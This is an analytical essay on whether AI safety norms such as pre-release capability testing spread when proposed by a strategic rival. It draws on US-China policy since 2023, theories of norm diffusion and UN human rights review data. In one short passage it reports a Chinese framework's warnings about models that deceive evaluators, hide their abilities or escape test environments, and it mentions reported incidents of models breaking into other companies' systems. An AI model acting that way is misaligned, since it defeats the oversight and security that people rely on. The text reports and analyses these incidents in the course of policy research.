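# Do AI safety norms spread when they come from a strategic rival?

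## The question and how it can be tested

Testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities before release is a central norm in AI safety. A company that has trained a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) checks whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer networks or evade human supervision. If the results cross a threshold the company set in advance, it adds safeguards or holds the model back. An early official version of this norm, the UK government's 2023 paper *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, recommends thorough risk assessments and thresholds set in advance.

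Officials and experts in both the United States and China have backed versions of this rule. In January 2024 President Joe Biden's administration was about to require American developers to report their safety tests to the government, as Boak reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (2024). In China, experts at the World Internet Conference, an organisation close to the country's internet regulator, have proposed shared tools for safety evaluation and international protocols for halting a model's deployment in an emergency, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*. A diplomat from either country could therefore propose much the same testing rule. The question is whether other governments would respond differently depending on which country proposed it, and if so, whether the reason would be the country itself or something that tends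 to come with it, such as the rule's wording, its cost or who was invited to help draft it.

### Norms, rivals and the source effect

A norm is a shared standard for how a certain kind of actor should behave, whether or not it is written into law. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) adopts the political scientist John Ruggie's definition of multilateralism, which includes the same idea. In that definition, states coordinate under principles that "specify appropriate conduct for a class of actions". An AI safety norm is one meant to prevent serious harm from AI, such as pre-release testing or keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions.

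A strategic rival is a state that another state treats as a competitor for military, economic or technological advantage. The same state can be a rival to one country and not to another. The United States and China are rivals to each other, India treats China as a rival and the United States mostly as a partner, and for many developing countries neither is a rival. How the United States and China respond to each other's AI safety norms is therefore a separate question from how other countries respond to a norm associated with either of them, and there is no reason to expect the same answer to both.

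The source effect is the difference in a proposal's success caused by who makes it, with the content held the same. Suppose 70 out of 100 officials support a testing rule when they aren't told who wrote it, and 55 out of 100 support the identical rule when they're told a rival wrote it. The source effect is then minus 15 percentage points. The effect is hard to measure in real diplomacy because the content is hardly ever held the same. It isn't necessarily irrational, since an official who cannot foresee every consequence of an inspection clause may reasonably suspect that the rival who drafted it can. Psychologists use the term reactive devaluation for the tendency to value an offer less because an adversary made it, and to an observer it looks much like reasonable suspicion.

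Hegemonic rule-setting is a dominant state's use of rules presented as universal to preserve its lead. Chinese writers complained of something like this well before the current AI boom. According to *Shaping AI's Future?*, a study of China's role in AI governance, some Chinese scholars argued after the 2008 financial crisis that a passive China would have to accept unfair rules made by the West, and under Xi Jinping the government set out to shape norms rather than just accept them. Some Americans now make a similar complaint about China, as the title of the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) suggests.

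This charge is different from the source effect, though people often confuse the two. A rule could lock in the leader's advantage even if a small neutral country had proposed it, and a government could resent a rival's rule even if the rule did it no harm.

### Four levels of uptake

A norm can spread at four levels: official statements, signatures or votes, domestic rules, and actual practice. Official statements are the easiest to make. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", as The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A signature or vote puts a government or company on record alongside others. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer in the original group of companies that signed the AI safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, according to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026).

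Domestic rules include both binding law and nonbinding guidance. TC260, the Chinese committee that writes cybersecurity standards, has published three versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework. In the second, which is not binding, the committee calls for a system of AI safety assessment. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, expect Chinese regulators to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than American regulators would.

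Practice is the hardest level to observe. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy everywhere in 2025 and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. The forum post *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* claims that the Chinese developer DeepSeek did no documented safety testing before it released its V3.2 model. Lee cites a report that DeepSeek does test for frontier risks but keeps the results private. These claims could both be true, because DeepSeek may have run tests that it did not document publicly.

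Governments can move at one level and stand still at another. In September 2026 Beijing rejected an American plan to slow AI development and released an updated risk framework of its own in the same month, as The News International reported in *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). There are ordinary reasons for this. A signature on someone else's declaration gives the sponsor credit and lets foreigners hold the signatory to their reading of the text. A domestic rule does neither, and the government that wrote it can revise it at will. The people involved also differ, since diplomats sign declarations and regulators write rules. And a government can give imported content a local pedigree: TC260 presented its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) as a way to implement China's own Global AI Governance Initiative. (Scholars call such reshaping localization.)

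Evidence that regulators borrowed a norm has to come from timing, shared vocabulary or open acknowledgement, because regulators who face the same technology may reach the same rule independently. The latest version of TC260's framework, *人工智能安全治理框架 3.0*, provides some evidence of borrowing. In it, TC260 warns of models that deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities or break out of a test environment into outside systems. It attributes its examples to industry reports, and they closely resemble incidents that American companies disclosed that summer. The same document lists export controls by "individual countries" as a threat to the AI supply chain. TC260 was evidently able to learn from American experience while protesting against American policy.

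### Four explanations for a refusal

When a government rejects a norm, the reason may be the proposer's identity, the norm's content, its material cost, or the government's exclusion from the drafting. A single refusal is often consistent with all four. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a worldwide slowing of frontier development and said that it would require cooperation with China. China's foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering", and the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", as ABC News reported in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The proposer was American, and he was proposing a slowdown, which Beijing might not accept from anyone. He also wanted Washington to keep its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which is a material cost. The Chinese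 government had no part in drafting the plan. Separating these explanations requires comparing cases that differ in only one of them.

If the proposer's identity determines whether a state accepts a norm, a ministry should reject a testing clause from its rival but accept a near-identical one from, say, Singapore. Its refusals should also become more common when relations with the proposer worsen, and offers of amendments, money or a role in the negotiations should do little to change its answer. Some advocates already act as if identity matters, though this doesn't show that they are right. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, for example, proposes promoting pre-release testing in China as a way of carrying out the Communist Party's own stated goals.

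A government that objects to a norm's content will object even when an ally sponsors it, and will usually have no such rule at home. The drafting record gives the best evidence, since it shows what clause the government asked to strike and whether it signed once that clause was removed. Translation complicates matters because, as Lee points out, the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Lee also notes that China's minister of state security began a recent essay on AI risks with political security, including fabricated videos that could stir unrest. Two governments can therefore agree to "safety testing" and have quite different tests in mind.

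If countries resist a safety norm because of the burden it imposes, resistance should be concentrated among those that would bear it. Pre-release testing burdens the few countries that have frontier developers and hardly affects the rest, so a signature from a country with no such developer is weak evidence of conviction. The burden may also be uneven among countries with frontier developers. Most leading American models are closed, whereas Chinese companies compete largely with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. TC260 acknowledges that developers cannot push a fix to every copy of an open model, so a strict check before release would burden Chinese companies more. If the burden is what matters, compensation or a credible promise that the rival will bear the same burden should soften the refusal, even if the sponsor stays the same. President Donald Trump responded to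 calls for regulation by saying that it could let China overtake the United States. Amodei is American, so dislike of a foreign proposer cannot explain Trump's resistance to his plan, but fear of losing a lead can.

Governments often object to the procedure by which norms are drafted, complaining that they were excluded. The complaint has a factual basis, since Natorski observes that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important international work on AI governance. We could distinguish this grievance from other reasons for refusing if a country that was friendly to the sponsor and had little to lose stayed out because nobody consulted it, or if a country changed its mind after the drafters let it in. In September 2026, during the American presidency of the G20, the group's ministers, including China's, issued a joint statement on emerging technologies. That fits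 the idea that including countries in the drafting helps. But the statement dealt with topics such as pro-innovation policy and workforce development, according to the Washington Examiner, and governments had little reason to refuse those.

### Who has proposed what since 2023

- October and November 2023: China announces its Global AI Governance Initiative. Biden orders developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results. Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, where the United States and China both join a declaration that warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".
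- March and July 2024: The UN General Assembly adopts, without a vote, an American resolution on safe AI for sustainable development and then a Chinese one on capacity-building, meaning help for poorer countries to use and govern AI.
- September 2024: TC260 publishes the first version of its safety framework.
- January and February 2025: Trump revokes Biden's order. At the Paris summit the United States declines to sign the declaration, and China signs.
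- July to September 2025: China proposes a world organisation for AI cooperation, publishes the second version of its framework and presents a further initiative at the UN.
- February 2026: The United States votes against the appointment of a UN scientific panel on AI.
- July 2026: The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance draws representatives from more than 170 countries, according to EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), a page from the EU's diplomatic service. In Shanghai, 29 countries sign the agreement that founds the China-led organisation.
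- August 2026: The White House settles the details of voluntary tests of how well American models can hack, as Rozen reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026).
- September 2026: Trump and Xi agree on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

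The change in US policy in 2025 helps researchers study source effects because it reversed the two countries' roles. Washington had proposed many of the safety norms, and Beijing had reason to suspect them. After the change, China more often argued for international rules and the United States objected. If only China had objected, it would be hard to tell whether it was reacting to a rival or whether its objections were particular to Chinese policy.

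Trump dropped a reporting rule that an American president had written, so part of Washington's resistance to safety norms cannot be explained by China having proposed them. Some testing then returned in voluntary form, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The timing suggests that incidents may move a government when proposals do not, although Trump had ordered the tests in June, before those disclosures. The scope of the new tests is hard to judge because the White House had still not published the framework in September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

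### What each kind of evidence can show

Survey experiments come closest to measuring a source effect in the strict sense. Researchers show randomly chosen groups the same proposal, attributed to different sources, and compare their answers. This isolates the effect of the source, but most respondents are members of the public, who face no consequences for their answers and do not negotiate treaties.

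UN human rights reviews involve actual governments. Each state receives recommendations from other named states and answers them one by one, so researchers can compare its replies to friends and to rivals on the same subject. However, states choose what to recommend and to whom, so a state may reject more recommendations from rivals because they ask for harder things. A state may also accept a recommendation without acting on it, and findings about human rights may not apply to AI.

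The history of nuclear, space and cyber norms covers decades, long enough to follow a rule from proposal to practice, and it includes agreements between enemies. But there are few cases, and the well-known ones are disproportionately successes.

Summit signatures and UN votes are public, dated and easy to count, but they reveal little about motive. A new sponsor usually brings a new text and a new drafting group, so a change in support may not be due to the sponsor, and a resolution that passes without a vote can hide considerable reluctance. National strategies and official statements, whether from the Global South or from Washington and Beijing, give reasons. However, governments choose those reasons for an audience, and "you did not consult us" is easier to say in public than "we would lose our lead". Chinese regulations and the conduct of Chinese laboratories can reveal adoption that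 doesn't show up in signatures. They are much weaker evidence of why it happened, and outsiders cannot count tests that a company runs but never publishes.

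## What theories of norm diffusion predict

Political scientists developed most theories of norm diffusion (the spread of norms between states) by studying human rights, the laws of war and regional security. The theories differ on why a government accepts a norm it did not invent. It may follow other states' example, give way to a dominant power, find that the norm fits its own beliefs, or take the advice of experts. Rivalry is a side issue in most of this work, so predictions about rivals usually require some inference.

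### The life cycle of a norm

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) sets out the best-known account of how norms spread, a life cycle with three stages. In the first stage, norm emergence, people called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. For example, Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the Red Cross and campaigned for armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutrals. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and eventually they need governments to take up the cause.

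The second stage, a norm cascade, begins once a critical mass of states has adopted the norm. Other governments then follow without much pressure from their own citizens, because the early adopters and international organisations praise those that conform and censure those that don't. Finnemore and Sikkink say governments are motivated by conformity, esteem and legitimacy, which helps them at home as well as abroad. In the last stage, internalization, the norm becomes so familiar that people stop arguing about it, as most people have about women's right to vote.

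Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norm cascades rarely start before a third of states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage provides the clearest numbers. Twenty states, then about a third of the world's total, adopted it between 1848 and 1930, and about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country adopted it without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations. Afterwards, countries adopted it even where nobody at home was demanding it. A third of the UN's current membership would be 65 countries. The China-led AI organisation has 29 founding signatories, though joining it is not the same as adopting a safety norm.

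It also matters which states join. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. Britain and France both produced land mines, so their support for a ban in 1997 mattered more than that of a country that produced none. The United States refused to join, and the ban spread anyway. A refusal by either rival would do more damage to a testing norm for frontier AI, because nearly all frontier models come from the United States and China. Both are therefore critical states. A cascade among the other 191 UN members would leave most of the danger in place, unless they used access to their markets as leverage.

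Under this theory, a government that complies with a norm to win esteem wants it from countries whose opinion it values, and a rival is seldom one of them. A rival's sponsorship should therefore hurt a norm most at the beginning, when it has few other supporters. Once a hundred states have joined, a government that refuses offends all of them, not only the rival. This inference goes beyond the theory's original cases, though, since neither women's suffrage nor the land mine ban began as a proposal from one rival to another.

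Finnemore and Sikkink also collect claims about which norms spread most easily. Clear, specific norms seem to spread better than vague ones. Campaigns also do well when they oppose bodily harm to innocent people and a short causal chain links the act to the harm. AI safety testing fits this second pattern poorly, because the worst harms it should prevent have not happened yet and the chain from an untested model to a victim may be long.

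The life cycle is limited as a guide to norms still in progress because, as Finnemore and Sikkink concede, nobody has explained why norms tip or how to tell in advance when one will. They also draw mainly on norms that succeeded, with a few exceptions such as the temperance movement, which was powerful but never reached its tipping point. If an AI norm stalls, a defender of the theory can always reply that the norm hasn't reached its tipping point yet.

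### Dominant powers and local owners

A hegemon is a state strong enough to set the terms of international order. It can bribe or threaten other states, but in *Socialization and hegemonic power*, Ikenberry and Kupchan (1990) argue that it can also change what their leaders believe. They call it socialization when leaders of weaker states come to embrace the hegemon's ideals. They hypothesize that this happens mainly after wars and political crises, when old ruling coalitions have broken up. They also expect it to depend on elites accepting the new ideals, whatever the wider public thinks, and usually to follow material pressure, so that leaders first comply and later come to believe.

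For AI, this suggests that safety norms spread from powerful states to the governments that depend on them. Governments that rely on American chips, cloud services or military protection would adopt American norms, and governments that rely on Chinese technology and loans would adopt Chinese ones. The two rivals would not adopt each other's norms, because neither can dominate the other. The change in US policy in 2025 offers a partial test. If dependence alone explained the spread of safety norms, America's partners should have lost interest when the US government did. If they kept the norms, the result is harder to interpret, because they may have come to believe in them, as Ikenberry and Kupchan would expect, or the United States may never have been the reason they adopted them.

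Women's suffrage shows that norms do not always start with hegemons. New Zealand, Australia and Finland gave women the vote first, and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later. Finnemore and Sikkink prefer the broader idea of prominence, that norms spread from countries others regard as successful, whether or not those countries are dominant.

Amitav Acharya, a scholar of Asian regional politics, puts the weight on the receiving end. In Acharya's *How Ideas Spread* (2004), localization means that local actors actively rework a foreign idea until it fits their own beliefs and practices. Acharya took the concept from historians of Southeast Asia, who found that the region's rulers had sought out Indian ideas of kingship because these strengthened their authority, and had kept their older beliefs alongside them. Four conditions favour the process:

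- Existing norms are still respected but no longer quite adequate.
- The idea has credible local backers whom people don't regard as "stooges" of outsiders.
- The foreign norm resembles some local one closely enough for local actors to join the two and cut away what doesn't fit.
- The borrowing promises wider recognition for local ways of doing things.

Acharya tested this on two proposals to ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. One was for an Asia-Pacific security organisation modelled on a European one, which the Soviet Union, Canada and Australia each proposed between 1986 and 1990. ASEAN's members disliked the idea, partly because it came from outsiders, even friendly ones. Indonesia's former foreign minister Ali Alatas recalled telling the outsiders, "Why don't you learn from what we have achieved". A network of Southeast Asian think tanks then helped rework the idea into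 "cooperative security", which kept the principle of including former adversaries but dropped the legalistic obligations and the link to domestic politics. This led to the ASEAN Regional Forum in 1994. China and the United States both joined, although China had feared that its neighbours would use such a body to gang up on it and the United States had feared for its alliances.

The second proposal came from within ASEAN. After the Asian financial crisis began in 1997, Thailand's foreign minister, Surin Pitsuwan, urged the group to relax its rule against interfering in members' domestic affairs. This suited powerful Western states better than the first proposal had. It still failed because it challenged ASEAN's most basic norm, and it produced only some weak policy instruments.

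These cases suggest that the proposer's identity does not settle whether a norm spreads, since an idea with a Soviet sponsor survived while one with a Thai sponsor did not. But two cases are weak evidence, especially when the proposals differed in content as well as in source, and the Cold War was ending while ASEAN considered the Soviet-backed idea. The source also mattered at the start, when members resented being lectured, and local ownership seems to have overcome that resentment. If AI safety norms follow the same path, governments will adopt a rival's norm under another name, leave out some clauses, and put a domestic institution in charge. TC260's safety framework may be an early example.

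Weaker states can also write their own rules. Acharya's *Nonhegemonic International Relations* (2008) argues that theories of world order have tended to privilege dominant powers. His later article *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders* (2011) examines the rules that weaker states create to protect their autonomy when great powers dominate them, neglect them or break the rules themselves. The main example is the 1955 Bandung conference, where Asian and African leaders, including India's Jawaharlal Nehru, opposed joining the great powers' Cold War military pacts. Developing countries that behaved this way over AI would be wary of both American and Chinese safety norms, and would focus on writing rules about issues the great powers had left out, such as access to computing power.

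*Alternate Norms*, a preprint on contestation, extends the idea to regional and global powers, which build parallel norms and institutions and so gain primacy for themselves. A Chinese resolution on capacity-building could therefore be a response to what poorer countries want, a bid for leadership, or both. The resolution's text won't settle which it is. Knowing who controls the budget and staff of whatever institution follows would be more useful.

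### Who may object, and whom governments believe

In international relations, contestation means expressing disapproval of a norm in words. Wiener argues in *A Theory of Contestation* (2017) that it is normal and can be useful, because people from different societies understand the same text differently. A later interview with Wiener, *The Concept of Contestation of Norms* (2020), distinguishes reactive contestation, which is plain objection, from the rarer proactive kind, in which critics try to clarify what a norm means or agree on how to carry it out. For example, a delegation that says "we reject this testing regime" is contesting it reactively, while asking who will run the tests and proposing an answer would be proactive.

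Wiener expects more dispute over broad principles such as human rights than over detailed standards such as fishing quotas. Applying a broad principle takes many further measures, and people can object to each one. "AI should remain under human control" is a broad principle, while a numerical threshold in a test for hacking ability is a detailed standard. Governments may therefore endorse the principle quickly but disagree for years about what it requires.

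Wiener argues that people contest a norm more as they lose access to the places where others decide what it means and whether it is valid. Fishers bound by a treaty quota, for example, can only obey it or break it, while the diplomats who negotiated the treaty could shape its wording. Access includes both a seat at the formal negotiations and the shared understanding that builds up when the same people work together repeatedly. American and Chinese officials could attend every summit and still lack that understanding. If Wiener is right, bringing objectors into regular drafting should reduce their objections even when the norm's sponsor stays the same.

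Treating contestation as principled risks being too charitable. In *Between Banyans and battle scenes*, Wolff and Zimmermann (2016) found that work by Wiener, Acharya and others attaches value judgements to contestation, often without stating them. An objection worded as a matter of principle can also serve to delay a burdensome rule.

Officials who cannot tell what a technical problem means for their country may ask experts for advice, which then shapes what they take the national interest to be. Haas (1992) used the term "epistemic communities" for networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Some of these experts then obtain posts in ministries and international secretariats. If members of the same network advise several governments, those governments' policies converge. Finnemore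 and Sikkink cite Haas's study of the Mediterranean clean-up, in which ecologists persuaded governments to set up new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists.

This route could help a norm avoid the suspicion that attaches to a rival, because a Chinese minister would hear it from a Chinese scientist. Arms control offers a precedent, since Adler (1992) traced the treaty limiting missile defences to ideas from a community of experts. But Haas accepted that the distribution of power limits what experts can do. In one of the special issue's own cases, the economic settlement after the Second World War, experts agreed only in areas removed from political conflict, and frontier AI is not such an area. AI researchers also disagree about how serious the gravest risks are, so they may not form an epistemic community in Haas's sense. The evidence for the theory is also limited. Cross (2013),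 in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observed that most studies had looked narrowly at groups of scientists in single cases, which can show that experts sometimes succeed but not how often.

### When the proposer is a rival

The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger asked why opponents so often fail to reach agreements that would benefit both. Part of their answer was reactive devaluation, the tendency to value a proposal less because an adversary offered it. Ross devoted a chapter to it, *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995). Recipients may reason that an adversary offers only what it can easily give up. They may also want a concession less once it is available and start to prefer whatever the other side is holding back, or they may hate to let an opponent claim a success.

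According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), American negotiators in the 1980s spoke of strategic stability while adapting its substance to favour the United States, so a Soviet official would have had reason to be suspicious. It is harder to defend the claim that people think less of a proposal because it comes from a rival, even when they fully understand it and can verify that it binds both sides equally. If that claim holds for AI, a government could reject a testing rule that its own regulators already apply.

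In *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), the political scientist Rochelle Terman sets out a relational theory of how states criticise one another over human rights. States risk little by criticising a rival, because there isn't much cooperation to lose, and they may damage the rival's reputation. Criticising a friend puts a valuable relationship at risk, so states do it less often and more gently. The governments being criticised know this. They can dismiss a rival's criticism as hostility, and may even gain support at home by defying it, while a friend's criticism is harder to explain away. UN human rights reviews allow a direct test of this theory.

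Terman's argument implies that the states that criticise most are the least likely to persuade. They continue because they care more about other audiences, such as their own citizens or third countries. Some AI proposals could also be aimed at those audiences. Unlike criticism, however, a safety norm normally imposes obligations on the proposer too. If the United States proposed mandatory testing for every frontier developer, American companies would also have to comply, which would be expensive. The theory therefore applies best to one-sided demands, such as a US call for China to stop releasing open-weight models.

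### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule shows how much a proposer's identity should matter to someone who reasons without bias. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government thinks a norm is 60% likely to be mutually beneficial and 40% likely to harm the government's interests. It then learns which country proposed the norm, and asks how likely that country would have been to propose it if it were mutually beneficial and how likely if it were harmful.

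A friend would propose the norm with probability 0.8 if it were beneficial and 0.2 if it were harmful. The government's new belief is the share of all the ways the proposal could have come about in which the norm is beneficial:

(0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.48 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 86%

The same calculation gives very different answers for three kinds of rival.

| Proposer | Chance of proposing a beneficial norm | Chance of proposing a harmful norm | Belief that the norm is beneficial |
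|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 0.8 | 0.2 | 86% |
| Rival that would propose it either way | 0.8 | 0.8 | 60% |
| Rival likelier to propose harmful norms | 0.5 | 0.9 | 45% |
| Rival that first binds itself at a cost | 0.4 | 0.05 | 92% |

How a rival's proposal should change a government's belief about a norm depends on how likely the rival is to propose the norm if it is harmful, compared with if it is good. If the rival makes proposals for show, whatever their merits, the proposal conveys no information and the government's belief should stay the same. The government has reason to become more suspicious only if the rival favours harmful norms. In that case, even an unprejudiced government can go from thinking a norm is probably good to thinking it is probably bad, without any change to the text.

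A rival that binds itself first does better than the friend. It might, for example, open its own laboratories to foreign inspectors before asking anyone else to do so. This is convincing because a country with a harmful norm in mind would rarely accept such a burden. But the burden also deters many countries with good proposals (the chance falls from 0.8 to 0.4), so governments should not expect to see such gestures often.

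Prior knowledge protects against the source effect. A government that starts out 90% sure of the norm, perhaps because it has run similar tests for years, drops only to 83% when the more suspicious kind of rival proposes it. Endorsement by a scientific body as reliable as the friend can also raise belief from 45% back to 77%, provided the body reached its judgement independently of the rival.

In this example, a government whose confidence in the proposal fell to 30% after hearing from the suspicious rival would be reactively devaluing it, because the evidence justifies a fall only to 45%. Nobody can make that comparison for a real ministry, because nobody knows what probabilities its officials assign. Even if a government were 92% sure that a norm would benefit both sides, it could still refuse the norm because the rival would benefit more.

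### Predictions for AI safety norms

Several of these theories could be right at once, for different countries or at different stages. But they predict different effects from changing the sponsor, the text or the drafting group.

| Theory | Prediction for AI safety norms | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Norm life cycle | Uptake is slow until about a third of states have joined, including critical ones, and then speeds up even among reluctant governments. | A norm has that support, including from the United States and China, and gains few further followers. |
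| Hegemonic socialization | Governments adopt the norms of the power they depend on. The two rivals do not convert each other. | Governments widely adopt norms from a power they do not depend on, or dependent elites keep rejecting their patron's norms. |
| Localization | Governments adopt foreign norms in altered form, with local sponsors and local names. | A government adopts a rival's text unchanged, or rejects a norm that fits local practice and has trusted local backers. |
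| Rule-making by weaker states | Developing countries keep their distance from both powers and write rules that protect their autonomy. | They line up behind one power's text without asking for changes. |
| Contestation | Objections decrease when objectors gain a regular part in the drafting. Broad principles cause more dispute than technical standards. | Countries with full access object as much as comparable countries without it. |
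| Expert networks | Policies converge where officials are uncertain and experts in the rival countries agree. | Experts agree and officials consult them, but policies move apart. |
| Reactive devaluation | An identical text loses support under a rival's name, even among people who understand it fully. | Support stays the same when only the name changes. |
| Relational theory | Rivals criticise each other often and to little effect. Friends do so rarely and to more effect. | Governments accept a rival's demands as readily as equally hard demands from a friend. |
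| Bayesian updating | The source matters less when governments know the content well, and a costly commitment by the proposer can outweigh rivalry. | Suspicion stays just as strong after costly commitments and independent checks. |

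## Evidence from UN human rights reviews

In the Universal Periodic Review, UN members examine one another's human rights records. The UN Human Rights Council has run the process since 2008, and each country is reviewed about every four and a half years. Any other member may recommend changes, and the government under review must then declare publicly which recommendations it accepts. It "notes" the ones it declines. The reviews are the largest available record of how states answer similar proposals from friends and from rivals.

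Before its review, a government submits a report on itself, and UN bodies and non-governmental organisations contribute information of their own. Its delegation then attends a session of about three and a half hours, in which other states share 140 minutes of speaking time. States made almost 80,000 recommendations in the first 33 rounds of meetings, according to McMahon, a political scientist who developed the system for classifying them. The 14 countries that came up for review in spring 2025 received 3,720 between them, according to UPR Info's *49th UPR Working Group* (2025). (UPR Info is a Geneva-based organisation that tracks the process.)

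Governments accepted 73% of the recommendations they received in each of the first two cycles of reviews and 75% in the third (Lane, *The Universal Periodic Review and the UK*, 2026). Accepting a recommendation creates no legal obligation, but the government agrees to account for its progress at the next review. Nearly every country has taken part, though the United States decided in August 2025 not to submit a report for its own review (Northeastern University School of Law, *United States Opts Out of Universal Periodic Review*, 2025).

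### How Terman and Voeten separated source from content

In *The relational politics of shame*, Terman and Voeten (2018) analysed 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions, which covered the first reviews of 192 countries and the second reviews of 112. For each recommendation, they recorded who made it, who received it, its topic and whether the government accepted it.

Terman and Voeten measured how close two countries were from their votes in the UN General Assembly. A statistical model places each country on a scale according to its voting record, so countries that vote alike are close together on it. One standard deviation, a common measure of how much a quantity varies, was about one point on this scale. The researchers also recorded military alliances, arms sales and foreign aid.

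To hold content roughly constant, they used labels that UPR Info's researchers had given each recommendation by hand. They merged 54 subject labels into eight broad issues and sorted the recommendations into three levels of severity. Recommendations at the lowest level praise the government or ask for very little, such as sharing its best practices. Those at the middle level ask for action in general terms, with verbs such as "encourage". Those at the highest level ask the government to change its behaviour.

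The model also included fixed effects, which give every reviewing country, every country under review and every year its own baseline. It therefore compares a government's answers to close and distant reviewers, after allowing for how often governments accept each reviewer's recommendations. Without fixed effects, a government that accepts nearly everything could appear to favour its friends just because they make up most of its reviewers.

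For each standard deviation of closeness to the reviewer, a government was six percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation, and eight points more likely to accept one of the most demanding recommendations. This fits Terman's argument that governments find a friend's criticism harder to dismiss.

Reviewers also made milder recommendations to friendly states. Each standard deviation of closeness lowered the average severity of a reviewer's recommendations by 0.13 on the three-point scale, so a simple comparison of acceptance rates would exaggerate the source effect. Military allies still made 1,454 recommendations at the highest level of severity, which left plenty of friendly criticism to study. At Tunisia's review in 2008, more than 50 of the 64 states that spoke used their time to congratulate it, and France avoided the subjects of torture and free expression. China's 2024 review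 was more mixed. Many states praised its record, but 36 submitted questions in advance, up from nine in 2009, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's UPR*.

### Source and content compared

Governments accepted 96% of recommendations at the lowest level of severity, 84% at the middle level and 56% at the highest. The table gives Terman and Voeten's estimates, in percentage points, of how much each feature changes the chance of acceptance when the others are held constant.

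| Feature of the recommendation | All recommendations | Most demanding only |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer one standard deviation closer in UN voting | +6 | +8 |
| Reviewer sells arms to the government under review | +5 | +6 |
| Reviewer has a better human rights record, per point on a rights index | +4 | +5 |
| Concerns women, children or trafficking | +10 | +16 |
| Concerns social and economic rights | +8 | +11 |
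| Concerns torture, the death penalty and similar abuses | −4 | −5 |
| Concerns migration | −6 | −12 |
| Middle severity rather than lowest | −9 | |
| Highest severity rather than lowest | −28 | |

Content seems to matter more than source, but the two estimates aren't directly comparable. The 28-point estimate for severity covers the full scale, while the estimate for closeness covers one standard deviation, which is only a moderate step. If the effect of closeness is constant across its whole scale, a reviewer three standard deviations closer than another would have an advantage of about 18 points, or 24 for demanding recommendations. So for countries at opposite ends of UN politics, the source could matter almost as much as severity.

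Even so, governments accept many recommendations from distant countries. A government that accepted 56% of demanding recommendations from a reviewer of average closeness would accept about 48% from one a standard deviation more distant.

The subject of a recommendation can also matter more than its wording. One of the five categories in UPR Info's original classification covers requests merely to consider a change. Lane's figures show that governments accepted only 51% of these in the third cycle, about the same as the 52% for specific actions, although a request to consider something should be easy to grant. McMahon and Marta Ascherio found that many of these requests offended deeply held beliefs, as when Western states asked African governments to consider decriminalising same-sex relations. An African government may refuse even to study that question, because it would have to report on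 the results later. Mostly Western states made the requests about same-sex relations, so here too source and content are hard to separate.

### What else the six points may contain

Terman and Voeten conclude that governments can react very differently to recommendations about identical violations, depending on who makes them. Their data cannot quite establish this, because they compared recommendations within broad categories rather than word for word. For example, a request to abolish the death penalty and a request to investigate one death in custody could fall under the same issue and severity level.

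In *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime*, Terman and Byun (2022) argued that states press rivals on the issues most sensitive for the target regime and raise safer subjects with friends. Suppose a rival asks a one-party state to legalise opposition parties, while a friend asks it to let newspapers criticise local officials. Both requests concern political freedom and demand a change, but the first threatens the government's survival. If rivals regularly make the first kind of request, some of the six points reflects content that the categories missed.

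Closeness in UN voting may also reflect shared opinions. Two governments that vote alike probably agree about more than foreign policy, so one may accept the other's recommendation because it already held the same view. The model controls for whether they are in the same region, which removes only part of the problem. Terman and Voeten also note that a government under review has good reason to invite friendly states to speak. Those states could easily agree beforehand to recommend something the government already plans to do.

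All of this would make the source effect look larger than it is. But voting is a crude measure of friendship, and random error in a measure usually makes its effect look smaller. A better test would follow the same two countries as their relations worsened and see whether one became less willing to accept the other's recommendations. Terman and Voeten could not do this because each pair of countries appeared only once or twice in their data.

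Other researchers have questioned how political the reviews are. Cox (2019), in *State Human Rights Performance and Recommendations under the Universal Periodic Review*, found that the recommendations states receive reflect their actual human rights performance. This is compatible with Terman and Voeten's results, because a country with a poor record can attract more criticism even if its friends criticize it mildly. States may also act out of conviction. *State promotion of global women's rights in the Universal Periodic Review* (2026) links the promotion of women's rights abroad to a state's commitment to women's political power at home.

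### Acceptance and practice

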